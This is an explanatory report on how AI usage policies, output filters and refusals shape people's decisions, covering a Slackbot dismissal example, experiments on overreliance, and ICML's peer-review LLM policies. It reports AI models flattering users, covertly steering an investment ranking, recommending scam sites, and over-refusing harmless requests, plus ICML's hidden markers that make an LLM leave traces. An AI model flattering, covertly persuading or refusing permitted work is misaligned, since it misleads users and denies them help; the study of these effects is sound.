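# How effective usage policies and output filters are at shaping decisions people make with AI

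## What usage policies and output filters are, and how they could change a decision

A usage policy is a written rule on what people may do with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The company that provides the system usually writes one, and employers, courts, schools and journals often add their own. An output filter is software that scores a request or an answer and blocks, replaces or alters it when the score passes a threshold. Both are safeguards, meaning measures to prevent harm from AI use.

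People use chatbots and workplace assistants to help them decide things like whether a symptom needs a doctor, which applicant to interview, or whom to let go. A safeguard acts on that conversation or the terms under which it takes place, but people make the decision later, often somewhere else and with other information. So a filter can block every answer its designers wanted to block without changing what people decide. Anyone who sets or judges a safeguard therefore needs to know its decision effect, which is the difference between what people decide or do with the safeguard and what they would have decided or done without it.

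### The safeguards a user may meet

An employee who types a question into an assistant at work may come under five safeguards at once, and different people control them.

| Safeguard | Who sets it | When it acts | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage policy | The company that supplies the model or the product | Before use, if the person reads it; after use, if the provider enforces it | Often nothing, until a warning or a suspended account |
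| Institution's own rules | An employer, court, school or journal | Before use, and again if someone checks the work | The rule itself, if the institution circulates it |
| Trained refusal | The company that trains the model | While the model writes its answer | An answer that declines all or part of the request |
| Filter on requests or answers | The provider or the product's maker, sometimes with settings for an administrator | Before the model receives the request, or before the user receives the answer | A block is visible; an alteration may not be |
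| Operator's instructions | The business that builds a product on the model | Throughout the conversation | A topic the assistant will not discuss, usually without the reason |

A provider's policy sets rules for people, and much of what it regulates happens outside the chat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from November 20, bar users of ChatGPT and the company's other services from automating high-stakes actions in employment, housing, credit, medicine and other areas without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, allows AI recommendations about individuals in similar areas if a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation reviews it before anyone acts on it, and the individual is told that AI produced it. Software inside the chat cannot detect whether that reviewer read the file or just clicked. Both companies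 monitor use and can cut off access, but a suspension does not undo what someone has already done with an answer.

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request. Providers train models to refuse, and OpenAI publishes the behaviour it trains towards in its *Model Spec* (2025), which ranks the instructions a model may receive. A few fixed rules, mostly prohibitions on helping with catastrophic or physical harm, override anything a business or user asks for, while businesses and users can override a larger set of defaults. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully meet the specification. The company revised the text in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), adding among other things a section on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the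 Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave, from the usage policies, which describe how people should use it. Monitoring and enforcement are further layers around both.

Filters belong to those further layers. They run as separate software around the model and make mistakes, letting some harmful requests through and stopping some harmless ones. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, whether the model or a filter does it. Anthropic's policy says that a user who runs into one of its real-time blocks has not necessarily broken a rule, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of the number of violations. For some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, people can apply to the company for access with adjusted safeguards.

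An operator is a business that builds a product on someone else's model. It steers the model mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives along with the user's messages, which the user often cannot see. Anthropic's published guidance on how Claude should behave gives the example of an airline whose customer service assistant is instructed not to discuss the weather. Under this guidance, Claude should assume that the airline has a legitimate reason, perhaps to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice on delays, and tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject. A customer wondering whether to leave early for the airport would learn that the assistant can't discuss the weather, but not that the airline set this restriction or why.

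A user may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model's training, a filter or an operator's instruction. The source matters to whoever has to fix a bad refusal, because the fix may have to come from the model's developer, the product's maker or an administrator at the user's own organization.

### Taking an option away, or informing the choice

Refusals and filters remove an option, such as a ranked list of candidates, or some information, such as a dose. Choice support helps users judge for themselves and leaves the choice with them, through features such as a warning, a stated uncertainty, a link to the source or a required pause. For example, a system could show a doubtful medical answer with a note that it may be wrong, instead of using a filter to withhold it.

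OpenAI's Model Spec assigns the two approaches to different risks. When a request is itself harmful, OpenAI wants the model to refuse or to give a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. When the danger is an honest mistake in the answer, such as an incorrect medication dose, the remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions. This division makes sense because a warning does little to deter somebody who wants the harmful thing, and a filter has little to detect in a wrong answer that is fluent and harmless in tone.

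Each approach also fails in its own way. Subtraction fails when the user gets the blocked help from another model, a search engine or a person, which is called displacement. It also fails, less visibly, when the user needed the missing information and makes a worse decision without it. Choice support fails when people ignore it, and one common result is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers. Even when choice support works, it leaves the harmful option open. Anyone who cannot tolerate a single bad decision of a given kind therefore has a reason to prefer subtraction, if it actually puts the option out of reach.

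In practice, products mix the two. Anthropic's requirement of a qualified reviewer is a rule in a usage policy, but it also works as a kind of choice support, because the recommendation remains available and somebody has to stop and judge it. Slackbot, the assistant in Salesforce's workplace messaging service Slack, can edit files as well as answer questions. The approval step for file updates gives staff a pause for judgement, but an employer's administrators can change a setting to let staff skip it.

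### Six steps from safeguard to decision

For a safeguard that works on an AI's output to improve anything outside the conversation, six things have to happen in order.

1. The safeguard covers the case. Its wording or its categories include what this person is doing.
2. Something detects the case. A filter scores it above the threshold, the model recognises it, or a reviewer notices.
3. The output changes. The user receives a refusal, a partial answer or an altered one.
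4. The user responds, by giving up, rephrasing, doing the work by hand or going elsewhere.
5. The decision changes from what it would otherwise have been.
6. The outcome changes for the people whom the decision affects.

A written policy can also work before anyone sends a request. Someone who has read the rule and means to obey it recognizes that a request would break it and doesn't send it, so there is no output to change. This depends on people knowing the rule, accepting it and seeing that it applies to them.

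A provider can change which uses its policy covers without changing the software. An earlier update by Anthropic limited its requirements for high-risk uses, including employment, to outputs that reach consumers. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses the products to make recommendations in those areas, and it specifically mentions evaluating a worker's performance. ConductAtlas, a tracker of companies' terms, lists this policy as effective from November 12, 2026. An employer's internal tool that was arguably exempt from the old requirements is now subject to the new ones.

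A usage policy can cover a decision that no software would recognise from the text of a request, because the purpose may not appear there. A request to summarise what an employee did last quarter could be worded the same way whether it is for a bonus, a reference or a dismissal. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation, the user's intent or how the answer will be used.

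Detecting a forbidden use does not always change the output. A provider's monitoring may detect the use only after the answer has gone out, and the provider then warns the user or restricts the account. An administrator may have switched off the relevant filter. The model may also identify a request as one its developer wants it to decline and still answer, because training does not fully produce the behaviour the developer specified.

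Even if the output changes, the user has lost only one source of help, and how much that matters depends on how easily they can find another. Someone with no time, no other account and no colleague to ask may drop the matter, while someone with a search engine at hand loses only a few minutes.

The step from response to decision is the easiest to overlook, because it depends on what the person would have done with the answer, which nobody observes directly. Some users have made up their minds before they ask, and others would have read the AI's suggestion and rejected it. In both cases, a refusal can be complete and cause no displacement, yet have no effect on the decision. A log of blocked requests mixes these cases with those where the block changed the decision, and the two can't be told apart from the log alone.

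Finally, a changed decision may not change the outcome, because a superior may overrule it or someone else may take the step that the first person gave up. It may also make the outcome worse. For example, a patient who gets no answer about a symptom may decide to wait, which is a bad decision if the symptom is serious. Over-refusal can affect the later steps as much as a correct refusal can, so a changed decision at step five is not necessarily an improvement. Losses at each step also compound, so a high success rate at the early steps can still produce only a small effect at the end.

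### A manager asks Slackbot whom to dismiss

Slack runs third-party language models inside its own systems, with protections it calls the Slack AI Guardrails. In Slack's example, someone asks Slackbot who their most unproductive coworker is, and Slackbot replies that it can't answer and may suggest a different question. Suppose the person asking is a manager who has to cut one job from her team by Friday.

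Whether the safeguard covers her question depends on a choice that her employer has made. Owners and administrators of a Slack workspace pick one of three settings for its content safety filters:

| Setting | What Slack intends it to do |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Block targeted profiling of employees, such as performance and protected-class information, in addition to everything under Default |
| Default | Block prompt attacks (inputs crafted to subvert the model's instructions), violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
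| None | Apply no additional content safety filters, while the other guardrails stay in place |

By this description, only Maximum is aimed at a question about performance. However, Slack does not say which setting its example used, and a similar reply under Default could come from another guardrail, such as the safety instructions that Slack adds to prompts, or from the underlying model's training. An administrator who wants to rely on the refusal would have to test the question under the setting in use. Slack also mentions that administrators may adjust the filters to stop them blocking legitimate requests, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information.

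In its acceptable use policy for AI, Salesforce (2025) bars customers from using its AI services to make automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a human makes the final decision and takes other factors into account. Customers must also be open about the AI's role and give the people concerned a right to an explanation. A manager who asks the AI one question and then makes up her own mind is arguably not using an automated process. Even if she is, she can meet the first condition by considering something besides the AI's answer. The policy may therefore permit, with conditions, a use that the Maximum filter would block.

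If Maximum is on, her question is easy to detect because she states what she wants. Detection would be harder if she asked which tasks in the project channel ran late, and then who had been responsible for each. Those are ordinary questions for a manager, but the answers together would come close to the list she could not get by asking directly. Slack's description of the setting does not make clear whether the filter would catch these questions.

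Next, the output changes so that Slackbot names nobody. The safeguard has now done everything a filter is meant to do, and an administrator testing it would record a success.

The manager still has her deadline. Slack says Slackbot draws only on messages and files that the person asking already has permission to see, so she can still go through the channels herself and read everything it could have used to rank her team. If she runs a small company and owns the workspace, she can change the setting. She can also paste the messages into a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using output about a person to make employment decisions about them, which is a stricter rule than Salesforce's. But Slack's filter does not apply in ChatGPT, and whether it answers depends on a different set of refusals and filters.

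After the refusal, she may still choose the colleague Slackbot would have named, because she notices the same late tasks. She may already have had someone in mind and wanted only confirmation, in which case she goes without it and her decision stays the same. Or the refusal may lead her to check sales figures or talk to a team leader, and she picks someone else as a result. The filter has a decision effect only in this last case. She keeps her authority to dismiss in all three.

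Even if she puts a different name on the letter, the personnel department may reverse her choice. If the choice stands, how good it is depends on what she used in place of the missing answer. A ranking based on Slack messages would favour people who write a lot in Slack, so withholding it could protect a quiet colleague who does good work elsewhere. But if she relies instead on her own impression of who seems busy in Slack, that colleague is no safer.

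If Slackbot used choice support instead of the filter, it would show her what it found and let her check it. The product already partly supports this, since its answers may include citations that open the original message. She might open one and learn that the late task belonged to someone on sick leave, or she might ignore the links and dismiss the person at the top of the list.

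## Which decisions a rule or filter can reach

The manager who asked Slackbot whom to dismiss meant no harm. She wanted help with a hard decision on a deadline. Content filters mostly exist to stop people who want help with something dangerous, and a filter that stops them may not help her decide well. Anyone choosing a safeguard therefore has to identify first what could go wrong with the decision. There are four main possibilities.

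| What goes wrong | Example | How the conversation looks |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm: the user wants to hurt someone | A user asks how to make a poison | The request or the answer often gives it away |
| Honest error: the user believes a wrong answer | A shopper pays a fake shop that the assistant recommended | An ordinary question and a fluent answer |
| Surrendered judgement: the user lets the AI settle something that the user ought to decide | Someone sends a partner a break-up message that the assistant wrote | An ordinary request and often a good answer |
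| Local rule-breaking: the user does something that only their institution forbids | A student hands in an AI-written essay on a course that bans them | An ordinary request, with no sign of the rule |

A single decision can go wrong in more than one way. If the manager treats Slackbot's answer as final, she gives up her own judgement. If the answer also overlooks a colleague's sick leave, she makes an honest error. A safeguard may prevent only one of these problems.

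### Harm that shows in the text

Content rules are best suited to preventing deliberate harm, because the text itself is often dangerous. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, and hardly anyone has an innocent need for them. A provider can write a rule against such instructions without knowing anything about the person asking, and a filter can check both the request and the answer for them.

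Filters work less well when the harm comes from what the user does with harmless text. A fraudster who wants a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice asks for the same thing as an honest bookkeeper, so a filter that blocked the reminder would mostly block honest users. Among people who mean harm, a filter mainly reaches those whose wording reveals their intent, and they have a reason to reword the request until it passes.

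### Wrong answers that look like right ones

When a user believes a wrong answer, nothing in the exchange appears to break a rule. How much this matters depends on how readily people accept wrong answers, which two research teams measured in 2026 by controlling when the AI was wrong.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on some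 puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment was a laboratory study with 359 participants, 121 of whom worked alone. The other 238 opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates the AI's effect, though. Many people reach the same wrong answer unaided, so some of those who "followed" the AI would have given it anyway. People may also have opened the chat mainly when they were stuck. Comparing participants who had the chat with the group that worked alone avoids both problems. The group working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Participants with the chat got 71.0% right when the AI had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, including puzzles where they never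 opened the chat. Access to a wrong assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Since participants consulted it only about half the time, the drop was probably about twice as large among those who read the wrong answer.

Access to the chat also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who faced more puzzles with a faulty assistant.

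If people kept behaving as they did here, access to the assistant would raise the average score as long as the model was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, so these results don't justify removing it. A filter could raise the score further only by picking out the wrong answers, which would require it to solve the puzzles, not just recognise a forbidden topic.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Scores fell, but people who consulted the AI followed its wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). In the third experiment, with 450 people, the researchers tried to make one group more careful by giving them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and by telling them straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group still accepted most of the wrong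 advice they received, but they rejected 42.3% of it, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling the two apart.

The experiment gave participants money and feedback together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Instant feedback also requires somebody to know the right answer, and nobody ever does when a manager is choosing whom to dismiss. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that puzzles with a single correct solution differ greatly from most decisions at work. Each participant also used the assistant only once.

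In ordinary life people can also decline to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how access to AI affects people's willingness to do so. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people leave any question unanswered. They picked questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

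In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. In a replication that replaced the live model with stored wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do on search pages, and people answered "don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

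Most of the extra answers were wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI averaged 29.6 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and people with it averaged 75.9.

Marcoccia and her co-authors then paid people 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for a blank, so answering made sense only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. People asked the model less often and got more answers right. When every question came with a reminder of the stakes, people with AI left 8% of questions blank instead of 2%, but people without it left 41% blank. The incentive was tiny, and larger ones might have more effect.

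The results show what people do with bad advice, but the choice of questions makes it impossible to estimate how often advice is bad. When the researchers tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The researchers have not tested whether people give up "I don't know" as completely when the assistant is usually right. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM Think interviewed Capraro about it. IBM Think pointed out that the experiments tested no safeguards, so they don't show whether a warning or a link to the source would have helped. A content filter would not have helped, because a wrong answer about the colour of a football shirt looks as harmless as a correct one.

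Some wrong answers contain something that software can check. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots questions about roughly 151 brands, including which websites were best for buying them. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it.

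Podqi's figures describe outputs, so they do not show how many shoppers would have clicked on a link, noticed something odd or paid. Android Authority, relaying a story in *The Guardian*, described people who lost money ordering from cloned shops that appeared in ChatGPT's results. The scammers copied brands including Russell & Bromley, which had stopped trading as a separate retailer in January 2026 but whose website shoppers were still looking for. These reports show that the harm occurs, but not how often.

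A filter can look up web addresses, so a provider could block links to known fake sites. This would miss fakes that nobody had reported yet, but it would catch some honest mistakes. Filters meant to catch misleading answers could also check other details that software can compare with a reliable record, such as court citations and maximum doses.

### Judgements that people hand over

An accurate answer can still take a decision away from the person who ought to make it. Even a perfect fact-checker may find no error in such an answer.

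Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied a decision with no right answer. They asked 240 people in the United States with some experience of investing to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's view, and presented it as its own judgement. It used the same company data in every group, but for half of the participants it also tied its arguments to personal details, such as age, job, income or values.

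After the conversation, 59.2% of participants who received such tailoring changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who did not. The tailored group's rankings also moved further towards the model's. Participants in this group noticed the tailoring and said that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent than the other participants did. Their rankings moved despite this awareness and the model's regular reminders that the decision was theirs. Because everyone received the reminders, the experiment cannot show whether they softened the effect.

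Everyone talked to the model, and some people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, so the 35.0% does not measure the AI's influence. The difference between the groups is the sound result, but it is limited because tailoring did not change how likely people said they were to invest in each company, and nobody invested real money.

A filter would have passed these conversations, because the figures were accurate and the assistant politely reminded users to decide for themselves. A provider that monitored satisfaction would also have missed the effect, because the ratings did not change. A rule could still address the effect by limiting which personal details the assistant may use in financial advice. Such a rule would restrict the product's maker, and enforcing it would not depend on finding a bad sentence in the output.

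Flattery can also sway people's judgement, and it raises their ratings of the AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

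The researchers then tested how such answers affect people, in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In the second, 800 people talked to an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Some got a flattering version and others got one that did not simply take their side. On seven-point scales, those with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the first experiment, where participants read about someone else's quarrel and a single AI reply. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that AI again. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anyone apologised.

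Their comparison is also, in effect, a test of a safeguard, because both groups had an AI to talk to and the researchers varied only how it responded. The difference in intentions suggests that a provider can influence what people plan to do by changing a model's habits, in conversations where a filter would find nothing to block. However, users would like the changed model less.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often people hand over judgements outside experiments. It reports a privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs,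 occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters.

In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent the assistant's text unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average.

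Sharma and colleagues describe most of this harm as potential, because a chat log rarely shows what the user went on to do. They do show that software can recognise the pattern across a whole conversation. It is less clear how a safeguard should respond. Blocking help with personal messages would also affect everyone who only wanted better wording, and a refusal at the fiftieth message would leave a dependent user without help in the middle of a quarrel.

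### When a narrow reach is enough

A provider could reply that none of this counts against filters, because they were built to prevent rare acts with grave consequences, not to correct film trivia or improve apologies. A narrow reach may be enough to prevent such acts. Suppose one request in a million comes from somebody who could use the answer to kill many people. A filter that stopped half of those requests would leave almost every decision unchanged, and its effect would not show up in a survey of users, but it could still prevent more harm than all the provider's other safeguards together.

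The reply is sound as long as the blocked answer is hard to get elsewhere and the filter doesn't stop too many honest people whose requests look similar. Both are factual questions that a provider can't settle by pointing to how serious the danger is.

A hospital that chooses an AI assistant for its strong content filters has learned very little about whether its doctors will accept a wrong diagnosis from it. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked people about their use of AI, about one in five said they always or often relied on it for medical advice, and one in six for financial advice. A filter that acts on one conversation in a million does not protect against errors that occur daily. Widening it to catch those errors would also block a great deal of good advice, because good and bad advice look alike. Safeguards against honest mistakes and against users deferring to the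 AI have to make answers more accurate, change how the model responds, or get users to check the answers and think for themselves.

### Rules that the software cannot see

A user who breaks a local rule may be asking for something that is acceptable everywhere else. A request for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War might come from a teacher who wants a model answer, a student whose course allows AI drafts, or a student whose course forbids them. The essay would be the same in each case, and the provider's filter has no access to the course rules or to information about who will hand the essay in.

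An institution that controls the tool can close part of this gap. An employer does so when it selects Slack's Maximum setting, and a university could instruct its own assistant not to write complete essays. But the restriction applies only to that tool, and most students have a phone on which they could use another. A detector that examines the finished essay comes too late to stop the student from using AI, and whether that use was wrong still depends on the rule. Local rules therefore work mainly through their wording. It has to make clear which uses are covered, and people have to be willing to follow the rules when no software can stop them.

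## Writing a usage policy: evidence from peer review and journals

A usage policy can ban AI, permit some uses, or permit any use that people disclose. Its writers also have to decide how precisely to describe forbidden uses, how to find breaches and how to penalize them. Academic publishing offers unusually good evidence on these choices because journals and conferences have tried most of the options, and one large conference assigned its rules partly at random. In peer review, experts score a submitted paper and recommend whether to publish it, so researchers can see whether a rule changed those scores and recommendations as well as the wording of the reviews.

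### The choices in practice

Rules on whether peer reviewers may use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, vary widely. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of computer science conferences and some general science journals. Some conferences ban LLMs. Many others, along with *Nature* and *PNAS*, allow them only for help with language, though some also let reviewers ask about background concepts. A few forbid no specific task, but require reviewers to disclose their LLM use and hold them responsible for what they submit. ICLR, a machine learning conference in this last group, also requires authors to disclose LLM use, and rejects papers if extensive use was not disclosed.

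Vague rules leave authors unsure what is allowed. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 84 journals that mention AI in their guidelines. Of these, 79 require disclosure and 64 allow AI tools for writing the manuscript. But 38 prohibit "content generation", 22 allow it and 24 don't state a position. An author who has a chatbot turn rough notes into a paragraph could call that writing or content generation. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford interviews Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure because nobody can say where it ends.

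Some rules are also easier to enforce than others. Under a complete ban, any sign of an LLM in a review is evidence of a breach, but if reviewers may use an LLM to polish their prose, the same sign could come from permitted editing. Saha and colleagues, whose work Kim and colleagues cite, ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often labelled human reviews polished with an LLM as machine-written. At a large conference, even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations. A policy that permits some uses may suit reviewers better than a ban, but it removes much of the evidence needed to enforce the remaining limits.

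### Two policies at one conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned LLMs from peer review in 2025. After surveying its reviewers, it wrote two policies for 2026. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the first survey went to 1,100 reviewers, and 150 replied.

The conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, as long as the service did not train on the text and kept it only for a limited time. Reviewers could not delegate their judgement, which meant they could not ask an LLM to assess the paper's quality, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or outline or write the review.

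The organisers first considered authors' and reviewers' preferences when deciding which policy applied. Authors required the conservative policy for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers and accepted either policy for the rest. Of the 16,824 reviewers asked in advance, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 50% would work under either. The organisers matched papers with compatible reviewers and gave each reviewer one policy for all their reviews, with a reminder on every paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), which announced the penalties, stressed that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the conservative one.

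Where people had left the choice open, the organisers could randomise. They did so twice:

- Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved 1,686 to the conservative policy at random and left 15,191 under the permissive one.
- Among reviewers who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, they assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers, so that differences between papers could not explain the result.

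The policy affected how people wrote. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy.

The difference of about 13 percentage points is more reliable than either figure alone, because the detector's errors affect both groups. It could still overstate the ban's effect, since reviewers who broke the ban had more reason to rewrite the LLM's text to look like their own. Part of the difference probably also comes from reviewers using LLMs to polish their writing, which only the permissive policy allowed. So the ban may have prevented harmless editing more often than it prevented reviewers from delegating their judgement.

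The scores and decisions hardly changed:

| Outcome | Papers under the conservative policy | Papers under the permissive policy | Reviews of the same paper: permissive minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not compared |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
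| Quality, on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Only the differences in review length, and in review quality between the two groups of papers, were clearly larger than chance would produce. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, rated the quality. Adjusting for length halved the difference in quality, and the difference did not appear when chairs rated reviews of the same paper. The permissive policy may have just led to longer reviews, which area chairs tended to rate more highly.

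These results show that the choice between the two policies had almost no effect on average scores or the acceptance rate, but using an LLM could still affect a reviewer's judgement. If the ban changed LLM use in only 13% of reviews, a shift of half a point in each of those would move the average score by about 0.06, which is within the margin of error of about ±0.07. Averages could also stay the same if some papers gained from the policy and others lost. Area chairs, who recommend whether to accept or reject papers, had no specific guidance on LLMs, and 75 of the 160 who answered a later survey had used one.

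The ban may have worked even if the acceptance rate did not change. ICML's *LLM Policy* lists four objectives, including keeping human assessment central and respecting authors who do not want their papers fed to an LLM. A reviewer who keeps such an author's paper out of a chatbot respects the author's wishes, as the rule intended, even if the score is the same. Someone writing a policy needs to settle its purpose first, because a measure that suits one purpose can miss another entirely.

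### The breaches ICML caught, and those it missed

To find breaches, ICML put hidden markers in the submissions. Human readers would not normally see them, but an LLM that processed the file would tend to leave recognisable traces in any review it wrote. Staff checked every flagged review by hand. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the conservative policy.

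The markers exposed 795 of the about 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, written by 506 people, and ICML deleted them. Of the reviewers it caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who must review other papers in return for submitting their own, and ICML rejected the 497 submissions linked to them. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews showed the traces. Some papers lost reviews, and area chairs had to look for replacements.

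The number of reviewers caught is a lower bound on the number who broke the ban. The method mainly catches reviewers who give the file to an LLM and paste its answer into the review. It misses those who ask the LLM to explain a proof and then write the review alone, and those who rewrite the LLM's text. In tests before the deadline, most models left the traces more than 80% of the time. The use of markers was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could work around them.

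Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after reviewing had ended, and received 1,311 responses. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the conservative policy, 165, or 22.5%, admitted using an LLM. The markers had caught between 4% and 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy. The survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught, so if the respondents were typical, more than 2,000 other reviewers broke the ban without being caught.

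Only a small fraction of reviewers answered the survey, and they may not have been typical. Those with ICML's top award for good reviewing were overrepresented, although correcting for this barely changed the figure. Some people may have been unwilling to admit breaking the policy, even anonymously. The detector's results suggest more AI use than the survey does, since it classified only about half of the reviews under the conservative policy as human-written. But the detector can mistake human writing for AI, and some of what it flagged may have come from the grammar checkers that the policy allowed.

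Publisher surveys also find widespread use, though they measure something different. *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) reports on an IOP Publishing survey that 348 researchers answered. IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* says 32% had used generative AI as a reviewer. IOP does not permit its reviewers to write reports with generative AI, but the 32% can't be read as a breach rate because respondents may have used it for other tasks or for journals with other rules.

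Reviewers also broke the permissive policy. Of the 425 respondents who had worked under it, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback (24.2%) or having the LLM draft part of the review (16.2%). This is higher than the 22.5% under the ban. But most reviewers had a say in their policy, and those who wanted to use LLMs tended to end up under the permissive one, so the difference does not show that permission makes people less likely to follow the rules.

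Among respondents who worked under the permissive policy, 40.7% had used an LLM to check whether the paper was technically correct, and 22.8% had used one to expand notes into full text. Despite its long list, the policy mentioned neither use. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they had not known what was allowed. A list of examples could help reviewers who are unsure what is allowed, and ICML could have drawn one up from the tasks that reviewers reported.

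### Journal policies and AI-assisted writing

Most leading journals require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals (3,585) had a policy on authors' use of AI in writing. Of these policies, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure.

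He and Bu estimated AI use from the words in the papers' abstracts. Their main method treats a large set of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI-generated text, which typically use adjectives at different frequencies, and calculates the proportions that best fit the observed frequencies. The resulting estimate applies to the whole set and cannot show whether a particular author used AI. The estimated share of AI-generated text rose sharply from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and its growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without policies. Three other detection methods produced similar trends.

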